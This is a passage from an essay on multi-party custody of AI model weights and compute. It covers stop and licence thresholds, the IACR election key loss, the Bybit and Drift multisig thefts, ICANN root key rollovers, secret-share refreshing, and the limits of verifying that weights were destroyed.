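The founders also have to decide who can keep a model running and who can stop it. A high threshold for starting makes sense because, if a quorum wrongly releases the weights, the host may make a copy that nobody can take back. Fewer founders might reasonably be enough to stop the model, since a mistaken stop wastes expensive computing time only until the cluster restarts.

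The decision to continue a run is harder to separate from the decision to stop it, because refusing to renew the run licence stops the cluster when the current licence expires. A separate stop order takes effect immediately if it reaches the cluster, and it can have its own threshold.

Some blockchain networks use different thresholds for different actions. Many have a security council, a small group whose joint signatures can replace the software that guards customers' money. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes several, including one at Scroll that has since been abolished. Changing Scroll's software took nine of the council's twelve members, but pausing it took only three. Relay's *Security Council* describes another blockchain service, where any one member can suspend an account's right to make withdrawals, but restoring that right takes a formal decision after an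 investigation. Lewellen and a co-author, writing for the security company OpenZeppelin, recommend a simple majority for pausing and a higher threshold for changing the software.

### How often a quorum fails by accident

Each additional signature a rule requires raises the chance that one will be missing. Suppose each of the three bodies in Buterin's *d/acc* proposal independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks, for example because of a broken HSM or a budget dispute. All three then sign in 0.99³, or about 97%, of weeks, so the weekly licence lapses in about 3% of weeks, or 1.5 times a year. If two signatures were enough, the licence would lapse only when at least two bodies failed in the same week. The chance of this is about 0.03% in any week and 1.5% over a year.

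Longer licences help almost as much. If the bodies kept the three-of-three rule and still issued licences weekly, but made each one last two weeks, the chips would stop only after two failed weeks in a row. The chance of that happening in a year is about 4%. But a deliberate pause could take two weeks to begin.

Founders may stop a cluster when they shouldn't. If any of the nine can stop it alone, and each has a 1% chance each year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Requiring several founders to agree makes wrongful stops much rarer, but also makes it more likely that too few will act in a real emergency. The last column of the table assumes that each founder has a 50% chance of recognising the emergency and acting in time.

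| Founders needed to stop the cluster | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that too few act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 25% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 75% |

On these assumptions, two or three looks about right, and six, the number needed to open the weights, would be a terrible choice. (The chances of a wrongful stop are slightly too high for two or more founders, because they count mistakes made months apart as if they were one joint order.)

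All these figures assume the parties fail independently, but often they won't. If a bug in shared signing software prevents all three of Buterin's bodies from signing in one week out of a thousand, the yearly chance that a two-of-three licence lapses rises from 1.5% to 6.5%. The pandemic affected all of ICANN's Crypto Officers at once.

False alarms can spread in the same way. Five of the nine founding governments share intelligence, so one bad report could persuade all five to stop the project. Five are enough to stop it under every rule in the table except the last. L2BEAT warns that an attacker could also create a false emergency to rush a council into approving something malicious.

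### The cryptographers' lost election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the world's main association of cryptographers, held an election through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and a three-of-three rule required all of them to contribute before anyone could decrypt the result. On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part through an honest mistake, so nobody could find out who had won.

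The rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from working out the result or reading individual votes on their own, and it did. The failure was at least easy to see, because the election's public page showed contributions from only two trustees. The association declared the election void and scheduled a new one to run until 20 December. It also adopted a two-of-three threshold and promised its trustees a written procedure.

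Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their part of the key and a 5% chance of being willing to cheat. Moving from three-of-three to two-of-three cuts the chance that missing key parts will ruin the election from 5.9% to 0.12%, but raises the chance that enough trustees will collude from about 0.01% to 0.7%. That seems a sensible tradeoff for an election among colleagues. MacAskill's founders have more reason to fear collusion, but they also have more to lose from a missing key, since they can't replace a model by holding another vote.

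### When no signature arrives

If ICANN misses a ceremony, it has weeks to try again before its existing signatures expire. A cluster, by contrast, stops serving users as soon as its licence expires.

The founders could instead design the chips to keep running when no licence arrives, and to stop only when ordered to. The choice of default matters a great deal because each one favours somebody.

If the project must stop when signatures are missing, whoever can withhold them has the advantage. Four founders could shut the project down, or threaten to do so until they got a larger share of the profits. An outsider who could block delivery of the licences would have the same power.

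If the machines keep running unless enough parties agree to stop them, whoever runs the machines has the advantage. When six of nine must agree to stop, the host needs only three allies to block the order. Stopping by default is therefore better against the defecting host that MacAskill fears, though the United States, with half the compute, would have the most to lose from it.

A missing signature also doesn't show why someone didn't sign. L2BEAT makes this point about Arbitrum, a network whose council can veto proposals. Votes leave a record, but a member who doesn't vote may object to the veto or may be away.

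That ambiguity causes trouble for thresholds that fall over time. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) describes wallets that require many signatures at first and fewer after each of several waiting periods. A chip's countdown could work similarly, requiring six signatures in the first week after a licence expired, five in the second and four in the third. This would let a project continue after members had lost their keys, but it would also let five founders override four who were deliberately refusing, by restarting the chips in the second week. The founders could avoid this by having objectors sign a refusal, and lowering the threshold only when members had sent nothing.

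The data key can't work this way on its own, because rebuilding it takes six shares no matter how long the founders wait. Someone would have to hold spare shares and release them on schedule.

Another compromise is to let a few people stop the system, but only briefly. Lido's *GateSeal* describes a panic button for a service that pools cryptocurrency deposits. Lido's members may need several days to vote on a pause, so a small committee can pause withdrawals immediately, for at most 14 days. Withdrawals resume automatically when the pause ends, although Lido's wider governance system can extend it in some circumstances. The button works only once, and it expires within a year even if nobody uses it.

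If each founder had one such button a year, and a 1% chance of using it wrongly, wrongful stops would delay the project by about 1.3 days a year on average. If all nine pressed their buttons one after another, they could stop it for at most 126 days. Two weeks is too short to restrain a host that has taken over a data centre, but it gives the other founders time to confer. If the site also needed a licence, four founders could then keep the site stopped by refusing to renew the licence.

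L2BEAT would rather let the network's operator trigger a pause, because councils that check things carefully are slow. Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours to act, on average. The founders can't follow this advice, because they want to be able to stop the data centre's operator.

### What Bybit's signers approved

A quorum offers little protection if its members don't know what they are agreeing to. Members at an ICANN ceremony know what they are approving because the request is complete before the session starts.

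On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, using signatures from Bybit's authorised staff. The money was in a shared wallet that required at least three signatures. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed the theft in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The staff signed through a website run by Safe, which makes software for shared wallets. The thieves, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, got into a Safe developer's computer and altered a script on the site. When a signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the script substituted a different transaction for signing, then restored the original details so that the next signer would see nothing odd.

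The transaction they actually signed changed one entry in the wallet's storage, replacing the address of the program that controls withdrawals with the address of a program the thieves had written. It moved no money itself, but it let the thieves empty the wallet without any more signatures from Bybit.

Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reported that the altered script seemed to have been on the site for two days and acted only on transactions from particular addresses. Safe's other customers would therefore have had no reason to report a problem.

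A higher threshold would probably not have helped. If three signers check independently and each misses a false transaction 1% of the time, all three will miss only one in a million. But Bybit's signers relied on the same website, so a page that fooled one was likely to fool the others.

The Bybit signers' last chance to catch the false transaction was on their own wallets, which may have shown the real one, but mostly as a long string of digits and letters. It differed from a normal transfer mainly in one setting, which Bybit had used legitimately in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers approved the messages without carefully checking them. At a root key ceremony, by contrast, Wessels wrote for CircleID that Verisign's representative reads the fingerprint from Verisign's own copy of the request, so a tampered laptop can't supply both of the fingerprints being compared.

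In 2026 thieves deceived another set of signers, this time saving the signatures for later. Garcia (2026) reported in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana* that they had stolen from Drift, a trading platform, and that experts again suspected North Korea. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could change the platform's rules with immediate effect. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the thieves misled two members into signing in advance, in a format in which signatures don't expire. Drift happened to change the council's membership on 27 March, which made the signatures useless, but the thieves had apparently collected new ones by 30 March. On 1 April they used these to take control, then withdrew about $285 million in about 12 minutes.

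BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that signers can withdraw, and a mandatory delay before major changes take effect. A delay would be especially useful under a six-of-nine rule, because one founder who spots a trick cannot block it alone and needs time to warn the others. On Taiko, another network that L2BEAT reviewed, five of the nine council members can approve an ordinary change, which users can veto during a waiting period, but an emergency change with no waiting period requires seven.

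### A request, a session or a policy

Even with accurate screens, the founders couldn't review a model's use the way they would review a list of keys. When they release the data key, most of the prompts don't exist yet, and the model's answers will depend on them. Somebody may also fine-tune the model later (train it further on new examples), which can change how it behaves. The founders can choose how much to approve at a time, but the more they approve at once, the less they learn about each use.

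| What the quorum approves | What it knows beforehand | What it doesn't know | How often it has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request | The prompt, and the answer if it reviews that too | What the user will do with the answer | For every prompt |
| Each session | The user, purpose, time limit, model and software | The prompts and answers | Perhaps daily |
| A policy | The rules and the program that applies them | Future uses, and gaps in the rules | When the rules or the program change |

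Approving each request comes closest to a key ceremony, but a busy service produces too many answers to check this way. A service that sends out 1,000 GB of text a day produces about 500 million page-long answers. If checking one took ten seconds, each participating founder would need about 174,000 people working eight-hour days. Every founder would also see the others' requests.

This kind of approval suits rare and serious acts, such as fine-tuning. The founders can agree on the exact training examples, because the file containing them has a fingerprint, but they can't tell from reading the examples exactly how the model will change.

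Approving a session limits how long a mistake can last. The founders might let one ministry use the model for a day, for a stated purpose and with a quota of requests. But a model working as an agent could take thousands of actions that day, and the founders would have approved them all without seeing any.

A large service would therefore have to run mostly on a policy that software applies to each request. Rivas and colleagues think a simpler check of this kind might have prevented the Bybit theft. A program that compared each transaction with fixed rules could have rejected anything other than an ordinary transfer, whatever the signers saw on their screens. Some rules for a model are just as easy to enforce, such as a list of permitted users or a ban on fine-tuning without a new vote. Others are much harder, because a program can check exactly where a payment is going but can only estimate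 whether an innocent-looking chemistry question is part of a plan to make a weapon.

Policies can also omit important details. Scroll's council had to approve changes to the network's software, but the developers could adjust some settings alone. Over six days they raised two of the multipliers used to calculate fees, and users paid far too much. L2BEAT points out that the council was formally responsible for protecting users from such abuse, but had not been assigned or equipped to monitor those settings. A model also has influential settings, including the standing instructions it receives before every conversation and the tools it can use, such as a web browser. If the policy covers only the program and the weights, the host can still change these settings without approval.

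The founders should also give the policy an expiry date. Otherwise the host could keep relying on it after the founders had changed their minds, much as Drift's attackers kept signatures until they wanted to use them.

### What a fingerprint tells the approvers

If the hardware is trustworthy, a matching fingerprint in an enclave's attestation shows that the machine is running exactly the program a founder approved, but it doesn't show whether approving that program was wise.

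The fingerprint of the weights has similar limits. Fine-tuning that rewrites the weights changes the fingerprint, so a founder would notice. But engineers often save the changes in a small separate file, which the program combines with the model at run time, so the main file's fingerprint stays the same. The approved software would have to reject such files or include their fingerprints in its report, and do the same for the standing instructions and the list of tools.

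A founder that approves a fingerprint someone else supplied is therefore in much the same position as Bybit's signers. Each founder should calculate the fingerprint from its own build of the source code, and someone in each government has to read that code.

Scroll's experience suggests that a council can do this kind of checking. The developers gave members step-by-step guides and tools for each change. Most members used them and often found errors in the guides. Once, a reviewer found a wrongly assigned permission that the developers had to correct. The developers could have supplied tools designed to mislead members, as L2BEAT acknowledges, but members could inspect a tool's code faster than they could write their own.

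Optimism, another of the networks, goes further and gives its council software to simulate a change before signing it, even on a computer with no network connection. A simulation can show exactly what one transaction will do to a wallet. The founders could try out a model before approving it, but they would see only its answers to the prompts someone had thought to test.

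## Replacing, cancelling and destroying what was shared

The members of a quorum will change, and a thief may one day steal the secret they guard. The custodians may then have to replace a keyholder, replace the secret, cancel a stolen one or destroy what is left. For a signing key, replacement and cancellation work well enough that destruction hardly matters, but custodians of model weights have to rely almost entirely on destruction.

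### When a keyholder leaves

A Crypto Officer who resigns has only a deposit-box key to hand over, so a locksmith can deal with any suspicion of a duplicate.

A Recovery Key Share Holder has an actual share of the key to the backups. IANA's key management policy calls for procedures for transferring shares and for recovering even if more than four of the seven are permanently lost. After such a loss, the remaining holders could not rebuild the key, but the working HSMs would still contain it, so staff could presumably issue a new set of shares.

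If a departing holder might have copied a share, the group can change every share without changing the secret, which is called share refreshing. On the clock of 13, Ana, Ben and Chloe hold 11, 2 and 6, which lie on a line that starts at the secret, 7, and rises by 4 at each step. They add a second line that starts at 0 and rises by 5 at each step. Ana adds 5 and gets 16, which is 3 on the clock. Ben adds 10 and gets 12. Chloe's successor, Dan, receives the third share plus 15, which is 21, or 8 on the clock. The combined line still starts at 7, so any two of the new shares give the same secret.

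If Chloe later bribes Ana for her new share, 3, and combines it with her own old share, 6, she gets 8, which is wrong. Ana and Ben can make the change without Chloe's help, because two points are enough to work out the third. They can send Dan weighted pieces of their own shares, masked with random numbers that cancel out. Anyone who chose the second line alone could convert old shares into new ones, so each holder contributes a line and the group adds the lines together.

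Refreshing works only if enough holders erase their old shares, which nobody can check. If Ana keeps her 11, she and Chloe can still combine it with the 6 to get 7. Under a six-of-nine rule, at least four holders must erase theirs, because any six old shares would still rebuild the secret.

If one of MacAskill's founders left the project, the others could refresh their shares of the data key in this way. If nobody took over the vacant share, the rule would become six of eight, and three founders could block use of the key instead of four. The new shares would stop the former member from helping to open any more encrypted copies, but would not affect a readable copy it had already taken from its own servers.

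Replacing a custodian who licenses chips is easier with threshold signing, because refreshing the shares leaves the public key unchanged and the chips need no update. If three bodies sign separately, as they could under Buterin's scheme, replacing one of them means replacing a public key in every chip.

### Eight years with one root key

Replacing the root key itself takes years. ICANN first did this in October 2018, a year later than planned. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, but the reports were confusing, and some listed keys that the root zone had never used. ICANN postponed the replacement until it understood the reports better.

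ICANN then planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted this plan. On 27 April 2023 it generated a successor, KSK-2023, which it never used because the HSMs were nearing the end of their manufacturer's support and the key would have stayed in use longer than they would. ICANN switched to another manufacturer's HSMs and generated KSK-2024 on 26 April 2024. Abandoning KSK-2023 delayed the change by a year but did not harm users, since no resolver relied on it yet.

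IANA's policy also forbids using a new key until encrypted copies are safely stored at both sites. If the couriers lose track of any copy on the way between them, ICANN has to treat the key as compromised and never use it.

ICANN published the public half of KSK-2024 on 11 January 2025. Most resolvers learn a new key automatically. When a resolver finds one in a list signed by a key it already trusts, it waits at least 30 days before accepting it. The standard, quoted in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), requires this wait so that the resolver sees at least two valid lists containing the key.

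The wait also makes a stolen key harder to exploit. A thief with the old key could sign a list that included a key of their own, but the resolver would stop the timer if it received a single genuine list without that key. The thief would have to keep genuine lists from reaching the resolver for a month.

By July 2026, over 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had KSK-2024. Any resolver without it would fail to look up names after the switch, so ICANN also prepared to postpone the switch or back out of it. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the August session produced four sets of signatures for the last quarter of the year, one for going ahead and three for these alternatives.

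ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, exactly eight years after the previous change. Four days later it announced that the switch had gone as planned, although it was still assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS.

Resolvers still trust the old key, so ICANN can return to it if something goes wrong. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the old key will appear in the root zone marked as revoked on 11 January 2027 and disappear from it on 22 March. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) records that staff made the signatures for that quarter on 12 November. The old key has to sign its own revocation, so a custodian who had lost the key could not revoke it this way.

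Replacing the data key for stored weights is much quicker. The founders can encrypt the encrypted file again with a new data key, without decrypting the weights. Opening the file then takes both keys, but the old data key still opens any earlier copy that somebody kept.

Replacing the weights means training another model, which does not disable copies of the old one. A model stolen in 2026 will have the same capabilities in 2030. It may be worth less by then to a company whose rivals have something better, but a thief who wants it for writing malicious software will care only whether it still works against the defences in use at the time.

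### Changing the algorithm

ICANN's next change is harder because it involves the signature algorithm as well as the key. Its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* sets out a move from RSA to ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve algorithm. ICANN would generate the new key in 2027 and finish destroying the old one in 2030. In between, it would publish the new signatures a quarter before the matching keys, then sign the root zone with both algorithms for about two years.

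Those two years are much longer than the 30-day timer. ICANN's security advisers could find no technical reason for them, and suggested proceeding once measurements showed that enough resolvers had the new key. ICANN replied in its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) that some operators enter trusted keys by hand or wait for a software vendor to do it, which can take months or years. ICANN also distrusts the measurements because, after the first change of key, use of the old key seemed to decline and then gradually rose again.

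Signing everything twice makes the root servers' answers longer, and most would exceed the 1,232-byte limit that operators recommend for a single message. ICANN therefore wants Verisign to shorten its RSA working key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits for about three years. Several commenters objected that this would lower the key's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each bit of strength lost halves the work needed to break the key, so breaking it would become 65,000 to 4 million times easier. ICANN and its advisers accepted the weaker key because each working key is exposed for only about 110 days, too short to break it with the capabilities they knew of in May 2026.

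On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

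The statement's assurance covers the post-quantum standards, which do not include RSA or ECDSA. That does not mean that either has one of the new weaknesses, but ICANN is about to begin a move to ECDSA that will last until 2030, and it may have to plan another change before it finishes this one.

Going straight to a post-quantum algorithm would not be simple. The shortest signature in ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes, about twice what fits into one of those messages. ICANN also wants resolvers around the world to support an algorithm before the root zone depends on it. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, can move within months because they control most of what they have to change.

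### A public key that cannot change

Custodians who license chips cannot replace a public key that the maker has fixed in the silicon. If they lost the matching private key, every chip would stop when its last licence ran out. If a thief copied the private key, the chips would accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked.

The circuit that checks signatures may be permanent too. If someone found a way to forge signatures under its algorithm, they could write licences without stealing anything, and the only complete remedy would be to replace the chips.

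Firmware that the maker can update avoids both problems, but whoever signs the firmware could remove the licence check, which would make the maker's signing key at least as powerful as the custodians'.

Designers could instead copy the root zone's two levels of keys. The chip would contain a fixed master key, used only to approve working keys for three months at a time, and the working keys would sign the weekly licences. The custodians still couldn't replace the master key, but they would use it so rarely that they could keep it switched off in a safe for most of the year.

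Another precaution is to put two algorithms in the chip and require a valid signature under both, so that a forger would have to break both. Post-quantum signatures are small enough for this, since a chip can easily download a few kilobytes a week. Threshold signing is more complicated with ML-DSA than with Ed25519, but the custodians could always sign separately. All of this has to be in the design before the factory makes the first chip.

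### Cancelling a stolen secret

Cancelling a stolen signing key works because relying parties stop accepting it. Nobody can take the key back from the thief, who can still make signatures but cannot do much with them.

Replacing the root key is fastest when resolvers already trust a spare. IANA intends to keep each new key in the root zone for about two years before using it, partly so that it can switch early in an emergency. After the revocation in January 2027, there will be no spare until ICANN publishes the ECDSA key. If somebody stole KSK-2024 during that time, many resolvers would take at least 30 days to trust a replacement unless an operator installed it by hand.

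A resolver that follows the standard drops a key as soon as it detects the revocation mark. But ICANN leaves the mark in place for 70 days, because resolvers store old answers and may not query again immediately. Michael StJohns, commenting on the new plan, wanted ICANN to double or triple that period. ICANN replied that the stored answers last for days, not weeks.

Some resolvers miss the message anyway. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still had the original root key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation. A thief with a copy of that key could perhaps deceive those resolvers and their users, but no one else.

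Weights have no equivalent to this, because a stolen model can run without anyone accepting it. It needs only chips, which run stolen weights as well as any others.

Chips might serve as the relying parties by checking each model before running it. If they checked against a list of forbidden fingerprints, a thief could evade it by changing one weight. A list of permitted models would work better, but somebody would have to approve every model that ran on those chips, and the thief could still use older chips that didn't enforce the list.

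The founders can sometimes make a leaked key or a stolen server identity useless. If the data key leaks and they are sure that nobody outside has an encrypted copy of the weights, they can add a second layer of encryption and delete the old copies. If someone steals the identity of a protected server, NVIDIA can revoke the GPU's certificate, or the founders can remove the machine from their own lists, and their services will stop sending it keys. None of these measures protects weights that a thief has already decrypted.

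The host of a defecting cluster would welcome a stolen licensing key and would block any message that revoked it.

A working key that expires needs no such message. If each key lasts three months, the host can use a stolen one for at most three months. After that, the chips require a new key, which can only be approved with the master key. This works only if the chip can keep time while the host controls its power. It also fails if the thief has the master key.

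### What a witness to destruction can confirm

Under IANA's policy, a superseded root key expires after 30 days in reserve, and staff must destroy it at each site's next ceremony. They must not keep an archive copy.

ICANN also destroys old hardware in front of witnesses. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) lists the destruction of two HSMs in Culpeper on 30 April, and the August ceremony included the destruction of two more in El Segundo. IANA published certificates of destruction for the devices' critical components, along with the usual scripts and footage.

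APNIC's *Destroying the Root DNSSEC Hardware Security Module* (2018) describes an earlier destruction, which anyone could ask to attend. For safety, only the administrator, the internal witness and a contractor broke up the parts. In *Destroying HSMs*, Duero (2018) told a mailing list that the fragments of both devices would be mixed with other internal parts in one bag and returned to ICANN.

A witness can check the device's serial number against the inventory and watch it being destroyed, but cannot tell whether somebody copied the key years earlier. ICANN's evidence that nobody did is indirect. The HSM exports the key only in encrypted form, and records show where each backup has been. A forgotten copy poses little danger once resolvers no longer accept the key.

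If the custodians have encrypted the weights, they can make them unreadable just as quickly by destroying the data key, which leaves a terabyte of random-looking numbers. NIST's guidelines on wiping storage media, SP 800-88 Rev. 2, call this cryptographic erase. Under the six-of-nine rule, four founders could crush the cards that held their shares in front of witnesses, and the five remaining shares would be too few to open the file.

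But copies of the shares, the data key or the readable weights may already exist elsewhere.

Inspectors could test a single machine with a proof of secure erasure. They would send it enough random data to fill its whole memory, then request a fingerprint of the data combined with a new random number. The machine can respond quickly only if it has kept the data, which leaves no room for the weights. Filling the 1.5 TB of GPU memory in a server like Asad and Grunseid's would take about 20 seconds at the speed they measured.

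The inspectors have to send all the data themselves. If they sent a short seed for the machine to expand, the machine could store only the seed and keep the weights. They also have to fill almost all of the machine's memory and drives, because a thief might compress a trillion weights to 144 GB, which would fit in a tenth of the GPU memory. The host must also be unable to send the weights to another machine during the test and retrieve them afterwards.

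| What the custodians destroy | What a witness can confirm | What might still exist |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | A numbered device is in pieces | A copy of the key from before |
| Four of the nine shares of the data key | Four cards are in pieces | Copies of the shares or data key, or readable weights |
| Contents of one server | It has no room left for the weights | Copies on any other machine |
| AI chips | Numbered chips are in pieces | Chips missing from the list |

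Inspectors can test only the machines that the host presents. A complete copy of the weights fits on one drive, which the host could easily hide. Inspectors who found it would know that the host had lied, but they could not rule out a hidden copy just because they found none. Even a developer who had deleted every copy therefore could not prove it.

It is easier to verify that chips have been destroyed than that weights have. Nobody can copy a chip, and a site with 100,000 of them is hard to leave out of an inventory. If a founder used MacAskill's milder variant and destroyed its own GPUs, the other founders could count the destroyed chips. This would be expensive, and the founder could undo it by buying more chips.
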